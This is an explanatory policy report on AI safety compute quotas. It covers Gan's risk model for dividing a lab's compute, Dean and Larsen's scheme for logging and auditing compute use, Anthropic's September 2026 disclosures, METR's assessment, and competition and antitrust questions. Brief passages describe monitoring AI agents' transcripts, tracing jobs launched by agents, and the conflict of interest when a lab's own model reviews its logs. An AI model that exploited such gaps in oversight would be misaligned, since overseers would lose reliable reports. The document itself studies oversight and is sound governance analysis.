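Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. When safety gets 5 percent of compute, the lab learns enough to halve the risk about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the lab has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so raising that share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

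Some of the risk builds up each month a model is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing capability research adds more months of risk but gives safety knowledge more time to grow before stronger models arrive. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself make a catastrophe more likely.

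Gan adds up the risk over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39.

### When customers are the cheaper source

Compute taken from customers can supply a constant safety share of 14.8 percent within the limit on lost services. This leaves customers with 35.2 percent, and Gan compares the two sources starting from these shares.

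Taking another percentage point of compute from customers reduces their service during the takeoff but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research instead delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. This gives safety knowledge more time to grow, so the point removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free when the takeoff ends.

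The downside of that wait depends on how much of the freed compute can serve customers. If all of it can, their share jumps to 95 percent at the end. If none of it can, for instance because the chips suit only training, their share stays at 45 percent.

| Where one point of safety compute comes from | Hazard removed | Services lost, as a share of the takeoff's total | Hazard removed per 1% of services lost |
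|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options when customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. If they would get more than that, finishing late would deprive them of a lot of compute, so it is better to take the extra safety compute from them. If they would get less, capability research should contribute too. For example, when customers can use none of the freed compute, the best constant rule cuts capability research to 40.7 percent, gives safety 14.3 percent and leaves customers their full 45 percent. The takeoff then ends a little over a month late.

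### Labs that spend most of their compute on research

Capability research becomes the better source once it takes more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, even if customers could use everything it frees. The pace of research depends on the proportion of research compute that the lab removes, and one point is a smaller proportion of 64 than of 50, so removing it causes about 0.09 months of delay instead of 0.11. Customers also start with only 31 percent, so every point they give up is a larger part of what they have. Below 42 percent, customers are the better source even if they could use none of the compute that capability research frees.

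Real labs have been on both sides of the upper flip point. According to an estimate that Gan cites, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, it used only about half of its compute for research and development. Anthropic was just below the flip point in 2025, when it spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models, by Epoch AI's breakdown.

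Anthropic's later accounts support the opposite conclusion. Gan calculates from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for other uses. Based on those accounts, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research, since Anthropic already has more customer demand than it can serve.

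However, the 73 percent includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety work. If these uses took more than nine percentage points, or about $800 million of the half-year's spending, capability research's share would fall below the flip point. Safety work could account for about four of those points, because Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. The accounts therefore support taking compute from capability research, but not by a wide margin. OpenAI's change between 2024 and 2025 suggests that a regulator would have to repeat the calculation every year.

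### What the safety compute buys

If customers fund a constant 14.8 percent for safety, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57.7 percent. If the lab also times the spending well, the probability falls to 51 percent. In the milder version of the model, the same well-timed spending lowers the probability from 25 percent to 14 percent. The similar results aren't independent evidence, because both versions are built so that the spending removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard.

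A higher limit on lost services allows a larger reduction. The table gives the limit as a percentage of the services customers would have received during the takeoff. In every column except the first, the safety share can change as capability rises.

| Limit on lost services | Customers pay, constant share | Customers pay, timed | Both may pay, and customers can use all freed compute | Both may pay, and customers can use none of it |
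|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the lowest limit, it hardly matters whether capability research contributes, and most of the extra safety compute comes from timing. The source matters much more with higher limits, because customers have less compute left and lose more with each further percentage point, while the loss from slowing research doesn't grow in the same way. Once the limit passes about 30 percent, which leaves customers only 22 percent of the lab's compute, taking the next point from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever customers could do with the freed chips.

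A regulator planning a small increase in safety research could reasonably take the compute from customers at a lab like the one in the model. Anything close to the larger floors some people have proposed would probably require taking compute from capability research as well.

### Spending early

If the extra compute is taken from serving customers, the best schedule starts by giving safety research over a third of the lab's compute. That share then falls in steps, back to 5 percent by halfway through the climb in capability. A much simpler rule does nearly as well. It gives safety 25.8 percent for the first 30 percent of the climb and 5 percent afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52.1 percent.

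Using the extra safety compute early is better because knowledge gained at the start protects against almost all of the later risk. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at that stage.

But "early" refers to capability, and the lower levels take longest. By Gan's formulas, the first 30 percent of the rise in capability takes about 12 of the 18 months, so safety would have its large share of compute for two thirds of the takeoff.

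The simple rule would be hard on safety researchers, whose teams would get five times their usual compute on the first day and lose four fifths of it a year later. In the model, learning responds to the new share immediately, but real teams need time to hire and prepare experiments. A lab following the rule would have to start building up its safety teams well before the takeoff.

The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in the takeoff, but in Gan's model, the best rules that slow capability research do so mostly at the start. Much of the disagreement comes from the model's assumption that capability research becomes ten times as productive during the takeoff while safety research becomes no more productive.

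A rough calculation with Gan's inputs shows how much this matters. It compares running at full speed with pausing for one month, during which the lab's compute doesn't grow and safety research continues as usual.

| When the one-month pause happens | Hazard removed if safety research stays equally productive | Hazard removed if it becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| At the very start | 8% | 8% |
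| Halfway up the climb | 2% | Nearly 15% |

The project's preference for late time is therefore right if AI speeds up safety research about as much as capability research, and wrong if AI barely helps with safety. AI agents at Anthropic have reduced measurable failures, which suggests that AI will help a good deal with some safety problems. But models judge untested proposals poorly, which suggests a smaller gain on others.

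The case for spending on safety early is harder to overturn than the case for delaying early. Gan shows that safety's share of compute should fall relative to customers' share throughout the takeoff unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive, and may still fall with a larger increase.

### Rules made before anyone knows how safety research works

A regulator would have to choose the shares without knowing how productive safety research is. To see how much worse the results are without that knowledge, Gan looks for a single set of constant shares that does reasonably well under 13 assumptions. These include weak safety research, safety lessons that partly stop working on stronger models, danger that continues after the takeoff, and safety work that also improves capabilities.

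When there is no spillover, not knowing how well safety research works raises the risk of catastrophe very little. With the 11.5 percent limit, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known and picked the best constant shares. The shares a lab can choose from don't depend on how well safety research works, and the best choice among them barely changes.

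Spillover makes a bigger difference. Gan assumes a rate of 20 percent, as does the AI Futures Project, whose floors show the effect. With 5 percent of compute for capability research and no spillover, the takeoff would end 15.1 months late. If the 25 percent for safety research has 20 percent spillover, the delay would fall to about 10.3 months, within the 12-month limit.

In Gan's exercise, a regulator who doesn't know about the spillover can end up with a probability of catastrophe 5.9 points higher than necessary, mostly because the regulator misses an opportunity for more safety research. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which leaves room for that research within both limits. If customers can use all the freed compute, knowing whether there is spillover would eliminate the 5.9 points, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce them. Auditors with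 limited time might therefore do better to measure spillover than to estimate how much each safety project reduces risk.

A rule can be close to the best available and still barely reduce risk. If safety research were a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9 percent, and the chosen rule would lower it only to 96.8 percent. Similarly, Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay only if safety research has some minimum productivity.

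### The assumptions that matter most

The table shows how the break-even share changes when Gan changes one assumption at a time. It also shows which source is cheaper if customers can use all of the compute that capability research frees, and which is cheaper if they can use none.

| Assumption | Break-even share | Cheaper source if customers can use all of it | Cheaper source if they can use none of it |
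|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main version | 63.5% | Customers | Capability research |
| Probability of catastrophe of 25% at full speed | 63.5% | Customers | Capability research |
| Takeoff of 36 months | 60.9% | Customers | Capability research |
| Exponent ε of 0.3 | 98.2% | Capability research | Capability research |
| Exponent ε of 1 | 41.1% | Customers | Customers |
| Value of services rises with the fourth root of their quantity | 239.9% | Capability research | Capability research |
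| Value of services rises with the three-quarter power of their quantity | 42.9% | Customers | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research | Capability research |

The starting probability of catastrophe, which people argue about most, doesn't affect where the compute should come from. How strongly research speed responds to compute matters much more. Greenblatt's formula for research speed implies an exponent of 0.45 on compute when people do the work, close to Gan's 0.5. If AI agents running on the same chips do all the work, the exponent becomes 1. In a takeoff that begins with automated coding, the exponent should rise towards 1, and above 0.85 customers are the better source at both extremes. This would favour taking compute from capability research early in the takeoff and from customers later.

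Evidence on customers' losses points in the other direction. In Gan's main version, the value of services grows with the square root of their quantity, so a 1 percent price cut would raise demand by 2 percent. Demirer and colleagues (2025), whom Gan cites, found that demand for tokens rises by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. That suggests each further cut in services would hurt customers much more than Gan's main version assumes, and that taking the compute from capability research would do far less harm. Customers may respond more strongly over several years, as they build new products around cheap AI, so the short-run figure probably overstates their losses.

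The model's results also depend on what it assumes about the period after the takeoff. Gan assumes the lab then stops capability research and the danger ends. In another version, the lab returns customers' share of its chips to 45 percent, although they could use more. A lab that slows its takeoff can then serve customers better than one that has finished, which offsets part of the harm from delay. In this version, the best two-stage rule ends the takeoff 9.6 months late and reduces the probability of catastrophe to 38.6 percent. Gan calls this gain spurious because a lab with nothing left to research has no reason to withhold chips from customers.

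That objection holds within the model, but a real company whose AI had overtaken the top experts would probably keep trying to improve it, so the danger would continue. When Gan lets the monthly danger persist after the takeoff, declining only as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent under the constant rule. The break-even share hardly changes, so the advice on who should give up compute still holds, but the fall from 75 percent to 51 nearly disappears.

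The regulator in Gan's model also deals with a single lab that has no aims of its own and obeys every order. The model has no prices, so it can't be used to compare either source with raising the money through a tax on chips. And the regulator can see exactly how much compute goes to each use, which would be difficult at Anthropic, which plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

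## Recording, reporting and auditing compute use

A regulator can see how a lab divides its compute only if the lab records what its chips do and an outsider checks the record. Dean and Larsen call their scheme for doing this Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. They think almost any rule for pacing AI would need or benefit from it. Such a rule has to reduce the inputs to AI development or make labs use them less efficiently, and a lab could obey on some of its chips while hiding what the others do. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and are "not very confident in any given detail".

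### The log

The plan starts with a database that records every job's GPU-hours, chip type, time window and responsible person or account. The other details recorded depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Who is responsible | What else the lab records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee who owns the job | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
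| External inference | The customer's account or key | Model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and usually the transcript |
| Internal inference | An internal key | The same details, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The team that owns the monitor | Model, number of tokens, the work it monitors, and usually the transcript |

Dean and Larsen's sample log includes an employee's 12,400-hour job on GB200 chips, with a file of evaluations and a set of reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks a model learns from). The job could be safety work, as the evaluations suggest, or it could be meant to make a model more capable, which is how labs often use such environments. A reviewer couldn't tell which from the employee's name and the hours alone, so they need to see the code and data too.

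The links between jobs matter most when AI agents launch jobs. An agent might use only 2,000 GPU-hours itself but launch 40 training experiments of 10,000 GPU-hours each. The links let an auditor trace all 402,000 GPU-hours back to one request and ask the person who made it what the work was for.

The log's one deliberate gap is the transcripts of customers whose contracts forbid the lab to keep their conversations. An auditor would know which model each of these accounts used and how many tokens it used, but couldn't read the conversations. If a lab ran its own research through such an account, the auditor would have to detect it from something odd about the account itself.

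### From the log to a published share

The lab next converts the hours to a common unit, then uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs by purpose. Anthropic already combines AI and human review to monitor its AI agents. Its system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most serious to people, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If a lab sorted its jobs this way, AI would make nearly all the decisions.

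A lab that uses its own model to review its compute log has a conflict of interest. Anthropic had its model Claude study how much of the company's AI research Claude does, and a separate copy of Claude graded the answers. For a compute quota, the auditor could run another company's model on the same log and have people review the jobs on which the two models disagree.

Then the lab estimates its idle compute. A lab with 45,800 chips has about 15.4 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If the jobs in its log add up to 14.3 million, about 7 percent is left over. If the lab counts all of the remainder as idle, it will also count any job missing from the log as idle. The auditor should check the figure against repair records and delivery dates for new racks, which show when chips were unavailable, and against electricity bills, because a busy chip draws several times as much power as an idle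 one.

The lab would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a lab at full speed and one for a lab that has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use | Full speed | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
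| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The disclosure would include the chip-conversion ratios, about 30 project descriptions and an explanation of the method. It would also list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, with an estimated error rate. That list could be the most useful part for a regulator, because it shows where to look next.

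An outside auditor then checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish it where misreporting has legal consequences, starting with the safety framework that California already requires from large developers. They expect a chief executive and board to check the numbers much more carefully if they could be held responsible. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

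### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic has come closest so far to a real disclosure. On September 17, 2026, it published three measurements of its own AI development, including how it divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reason for choosing compute: it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

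IT之家 reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety research. Safety's share was about 12 percent for the part of the research that AI itself carried out.

If AI-run work is part of the same total, the two figures imply that it used at most half of all research compute, since otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6 percent of that total. They also imply that safety got less than 6 percent of the compute used for the remaining research. For example, if AI-run work used a fifth of research compute, safety got about 4.5 percent of the rest.

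Anthropic considers its figure conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. This approach is close to Dean and Larsen's rule, and it makes the figure harder to inflate. However, the 6 percent figure doesn't show how much mixed work there was. If mixed work used another 10 percent of research compute, a lab with a looser definition could report 16 percent for the same projects.

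The company also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

One week of data is not enough to judge a quota reliably. If a lab's safety teams use 600,000 GPU-hours every week and all its research normally uses 10 million, safety's share is 6 percent. The share falls to 4 percent in a week when a big training run adds 5 million hours, and rises to 8 percent in a week when the lab pauses some training and total research use drops to 7.5 million. A lab that could choose which week to publish could therefore double its reported share without changing its safety work. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its week this way, but reports covering every week would rule out that possibility.

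Anthropic describes these measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside team from METR was already working inside the company. Its assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data, employee surveys, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

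EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic calls this "employee-like access", though Lorica notes that the team couldn't examine every internal system or use the unreleased models freely. According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It accepts free use of their models, however.

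METR was studying the acceleration of Anthropic's research, not auditing how the company divided its compute, but the compute data still mattered. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerned all research compute, including the experiments that precede a large training run. If Anthropic published its total research compute every two weeks, outsiders could test that objection.

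They can't do so now, partly because of the terms of METR's access. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic described its extensive redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

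METR's main estimate was a doubling in speed, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. Without the private evidence, outsiders have little basis for choosing between these numbers.

A compute quota should be easier to audit under such terms, because the public mostly needs the shares and only the auditor needs the underlying hours. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish but that evaluators may see. The company has still published the 6 percent figure, so it evidently considers at least some shares less sensitive than totals.

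Outside reviewers can catch errors in an AI developer's own risk reports, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a small staff survey had counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low but thought the report's evidence didn't establish this.

The next risk report had a subtler problem. The public version, published in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more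 informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, although it agreed that catastrophic risks were low.

The same thing could easily happen with a cap. A lab whose internal estimate for capability research was 19.7 percent, give or take three points, could truthfully announce that its estimate was below 20 percent. A disclosure should therefore give the central estimate and the range, and the auditor should see the calculations behind both.

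Auditing every two weeks would take more people than METR had. Its assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If auditing each disclosure took as much work, every lab would need about 14 full-time auditors. The real number could be lower, because software could do much of the checking once the log existed, and METR's question was broader. But a lab close to a binding cap might be much less helpful than Anthropic, which had invited METR in.

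Anthropic says evaluators need to be expert and independent, which includes owning no Anthropic stock. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says tests should also be repeatable. For compute, this would mean giving a second auditor the same log and comparing the shares of compute each auditor calculates. Amodei has since proposed legally requiring both audits and evaluators inside the labs.

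### How misreporting would show

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A lab that stood to lose its lead would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about outside compute and wrongly classified projects. Each kind of misreporting leaves different traces.

| Kind of misreporting | Effect on the disclosure | Where an auditor could notice it |
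|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | The total is too low | Sales, rental and delivery records include chips that the lab didn't list |
| Jobs missing from the log | Idle compute is too high | Supposedly idle chips draw a lot of power or exchange a lot of data |
| Work moved to other companies | The hours never enter the log | The lab pays outside firms, or uses data and models that its own jobs didn't produce |
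| Mislabelled projects | The total is right but the shares are wrong | Code, datasets and interviews don't match the label, or a training team uses the results |

Work that a lab runs on other companies' chips is especially hard to rule out. An auditor inside the lab can't inspect those chips, but can read the lab's contracts and ask where an unexplained model or dataset came from.

Researchers can mislabel projects without lying. If managers approve safety projects faster once a cap takes effect, researchers with a borderline project will tend to emphasise its safety side. After a year of these small choices, the published share of compute used for safety could be quite inaccurate, even though every researcher could defend their own label. An auditor could check for this by reclassifying a few old projects under the current labels and comparing the results with the original classifications.

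### What a sample of 30 projects can catch

The 30 projects in each disclosure come from the work that the lab has declared to be something other than capability research. A project's chance of selection is proportional to its compute. If a fraction m of that compute is mislabelled and the reviewer recognises every case, the probability of finding at least one is

probability = 1 − (1 − m)^30

The sample has a 96 percent chance of exposing mislabelling if 10 percent of the compute is mislabelled, but only a 45 percent chance if 2 percent is. The table also shows the chances for a reviewer who recognises half the mislabelled cases, and for a perfect reviewer who checks a new sample in each of six disclosures, which together cover about a quarter of a year.

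| Mislabelled share of the declared work | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who spots half the cases | Perfect reviewer, six disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 97% |
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 84% |

Repeated sampling makes long-running deception risky, even at low levels, but it is much less effective against a lab that mislabels one short project and then stops.

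Choosing projects for review in proportion to the compute they use is essential. If a lab has 1,000 projects and one mislabelled project uses 10 percent of the compute, a sample of 30 that gives every project an equal chance will include it only 3 percent of the time. When selection is in proportion to compute, the lab can't lower the risk of selection by splitting the project into a hundred pieces, because the chance of selecting at least one piece is the same as for the whole project. Splitting might still make each piece look more innocent, so the reviewer needs to know which jobs are linked.

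If a perfect reviewer checks a sample of 30 projects and finds none mislabelled, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the mislabelled share is no more than about 9.5 percent. The amount of compute this represents depends on the size of the category. In Dean and Larsen's full-speed example, research with little effect on capability uses 4 percent of the lab's compute, so the undetected part would be at most 0.4 percent of the total. Under the AI Futures Project's larger safety floor of 25 percent, it could be 2.4 percent of the total, nearly half of the 5 percent left for capability research. A regulator that raised the floor should therefore raise the sample size too. It would need to sample 149 projects to have a 95 percent chance of catching a mislabelled share of 2 percent.

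Reviewers will also flag some honest projects. If they wrongly flag 3 percent of honest projects, 60 percent of fully honest disclosures will contain at least one disputed project. A flag should lead to a second review, with access to the code and the researchers, before anyone treats it as a violation.

The biggest weakness of sampling research projects is that it misses work disguised as something else, such as customer traffic. In the second example disclosure, customers use 51 percent of the compute. If the lab hid 1 percent of its total compute there, the hidden work would make up only 2 percent of the category, and even a perfect reviewer with 30 samples of customer traffic would catch it only 45 percent of the time. The reviewer would catch the same amount 94 percent of the time if it were hidden in the 11 percent that goes to research with little effect on capability. A lab that wanted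 to cheat would prefer the largest category, which is also the one with missing transcripts.

Auditors can add targeted checks to random ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capability research. This works well for big training runs, but auditors would still need to sample small experiments, whose combined compute can be large.

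### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if labs were under significant pressure to cheat. This is the designers' own estimate, and it rests on argument, since nobody has yet tried the measures on a lab determined to get around them.

If the 6 percent means percentage points of a lab's total compute, that margin is tolerable for some quotas but too large for others. A lab that reported using 15 percent for capability research, its cap, could really be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the rule allows. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would go about 16 percent faster than at the cap if people did the work, and 40 percent faster if AI agents on the same chips did all of it. Even at 21 percent, its research would still be considerably slower than at the 66 percent in Dean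 and Larsen's first example.

For a 5 percent safety floor, the error would be larger than the quota, so the lab could report full compliance while giving safety research nothing. The auditor would have to examine safety projects much more closely than the other entries in the log, which should be feasible because there are far fewer of them.

A regulator could also leave a margin for underreporting. To be confident that capability research stayed below 15 percent, it could require labs to report no more than 9 percent. But an honest lab with accurate records would then lose two fifths of its permitted capability research because other labs might cheat. Letting labs with better records use a smaller margin would give labs a reason to cooperate with the auditors.

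### Checking the chips themselves

So far the auditor has relied mainly on the lab's own log. Cloud companies can provide a second count, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. This count is more useful for auditing OpenAI and Anthropic than Google, which runs its models largely on its own hardware, so its auditors would need other evidence.

Cloud companies may also notice when developers split or alter their computing jobs to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examine how developers might do this and propose a detection method based on what cloud companies can realistically observe. They conclude that it would probably work.

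Splitting a training run into several smaller ones is a bigger threat to rules about individual models than to a quota. A developer could try to avoid a threshold of 10^25 operations this way, but under a quota all the pieces still count towards the lab's total. Splitting would help the lab only if small jobs were exempt, or if the lab used several cloud companies and nobody combined their records. Westover and Sheffield's suggestion to treat small activities as negligible should therefore apply to a project's total compute across all its jobs.

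An auditor can visit a data centre to confirm that the chips in a lab's inventory exist, but this won't reveal chips missing from the inventory. To find those, the auditor has to start from records the lab doesn't control, such as manufacturers' sales, and check whether each chip appears in the inventory. If 1 percent of the chips sold to the lab were missing from the inventory, tracing 300 sold chips at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. One percent of a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 17,000 H100s. Chips bought through another company are harder to find, because the sales records would name that company as the buyer.

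Network sensors can help auditors tell what type of computing chips are doing. Thousands of chips training a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips serving customers can work separately in small groups, and most of the data they send out of the building is text. If thousands of chips that are supposed to be serving customers keep exchanging large amounts of data with each other, the auditor would have good reason to ask questions.

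Monitoring a site's external network traffic could also reveal work shared with undeclared chips elsewhere. A site generating a million tokens a second would send out roughly 4 megabytes of text a second. At that rate, one copy of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take almost three days to send. Training a model across two sites normally requires them to exchange updates of about that size repeatedly, so the traffic would stand out. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this check.

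None of these measurements shows much about what the compute is used for. Reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of making models more capable, consists largely of a model writing out attempts at a task, so its network traffic can look a lot like that from serving customers. Training a model to be honest and training it to write better code can use the same chips, software and number of hours, and electricity meters and network sensors would then give nearly identical readings for both.

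The log can narrow this gap if auditors confirm that it matches what the chips did. They could pick a short stretch of a job at random, rerun the recorded code on the recorded data using their own hardware, and compare the results with those the lab saved at the time. A lab that had logged a harmless experiment while running a different one would be unlikely to pass. Small numerical differences between chips complicate the comparison, and the auditors would need secure machines because they would be handling the lab's most valuable code.

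This would show the auditors which code and data the lab used, but they would still have to read both to judge the purpose. For the honesty training, the only visible difference might be a few thousand examples in a dataset.

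## Enforcing quotas across competing labs

### What a lab loses by going first

An auditor can confirm that a lab has kept its quota, but the lab still needs a reason to keep it when its rivals have no quota. A lab that cuts capability research finishes its next model later. If its rivals don't make the same cut, the lab may lose customers and investors to them, and then have less money for safety too.

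*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between three equal labs. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and a lab that finishes the takeoff a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning. If all three finish a year later, their odds of winning don't change.

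Gan measures a lab's hurry by how much another month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard for the lab to accept it. A lab choosing alone would require a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 7.5 points come from competition for the prize, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 0.25 from preferring profits sooner. Labs choosing one research share together would require a reduction of 0.25 points.

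At full speed, each of the three labs uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The table shows what happens when one lab cuts its share and the others respond.

| Share at the restrained lab | Share its rivals choose | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
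| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab acting alone gets less than a third of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. By Gan's formulas, a lab acting alone at 5 percent would finish about 14 months behind its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in seven. Under a common rule, its chance would stay at one in three.

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model's labs would spend 50 percent on capability research, so these figures don't measure how hard real labs race. The model also omits revenue from customers. A lab that cuts research can sell more services in the meantime, which would reduce the loss.

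The model also shows a weakness of safety floors. If every lab had to give 25 percent of its compute to safety but could use the rest freely, the labs would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. Real labs wouldn't go that far because they need paying customers, but a regulator who wants slower progress should combine a safety floor with a cap.

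### Published commitments

The quickest route is for each lab to announce its own quota. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs have shared safety standards.

Companies can also withdraw commitments they have announced. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. The third version dropped this commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised this and other decisions. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company raises industry standards far more effectively when it is at the frontier. If he is right, a lab shouldn't keep a costly quota for long when its rivals have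 none.

A lab could instead promise to keep a cap for as long as its rivals keep theirs. This works only if the labs find out quickly when one of them stops. Suppose all of them hold capability research to 20 percent and one secretly returns to 50 percent. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, it then works 1.58 times as fast as the others. It gains a little over a week on them if they find out after two weeks, and more than seven weeks if they find out after a quarter. Dean and Larsen argue that verified disclosures would let competitors trust a company that says it is pacing, and the example suggests that frequent disclosures matter as much as accurate ones.

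### Agreements between labs

The closest thing to a joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more bluntly summarizes the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

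The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the labs race exactly as before. It leaves room for Congress to make the four layers of control compulsory later, but even then each lab would choose its own pace. The most useful part for a quota is each company's promise to have an outside auditor, who could also check a compute log.

Some critics don't want the companies to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The choice of quota can favour the leader. If one lab has 300 million GPU-hours a quarter and another has 100 million, capping capability research at 20 percent of each lab's compute allows them 60 million and 20 million hours, which preserves the bigger lab's advantage. A cap of 20 million hours for each lab would remove that advantage,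 but the bigger lab would presumably resist it.

### Antitrust

A cap that rivals agree on privately may also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and slower research makes customers wait longer for better products.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed national class. They allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three responded in agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the letter of July 2026. They say the slowdown makes a paid subscription worth less.

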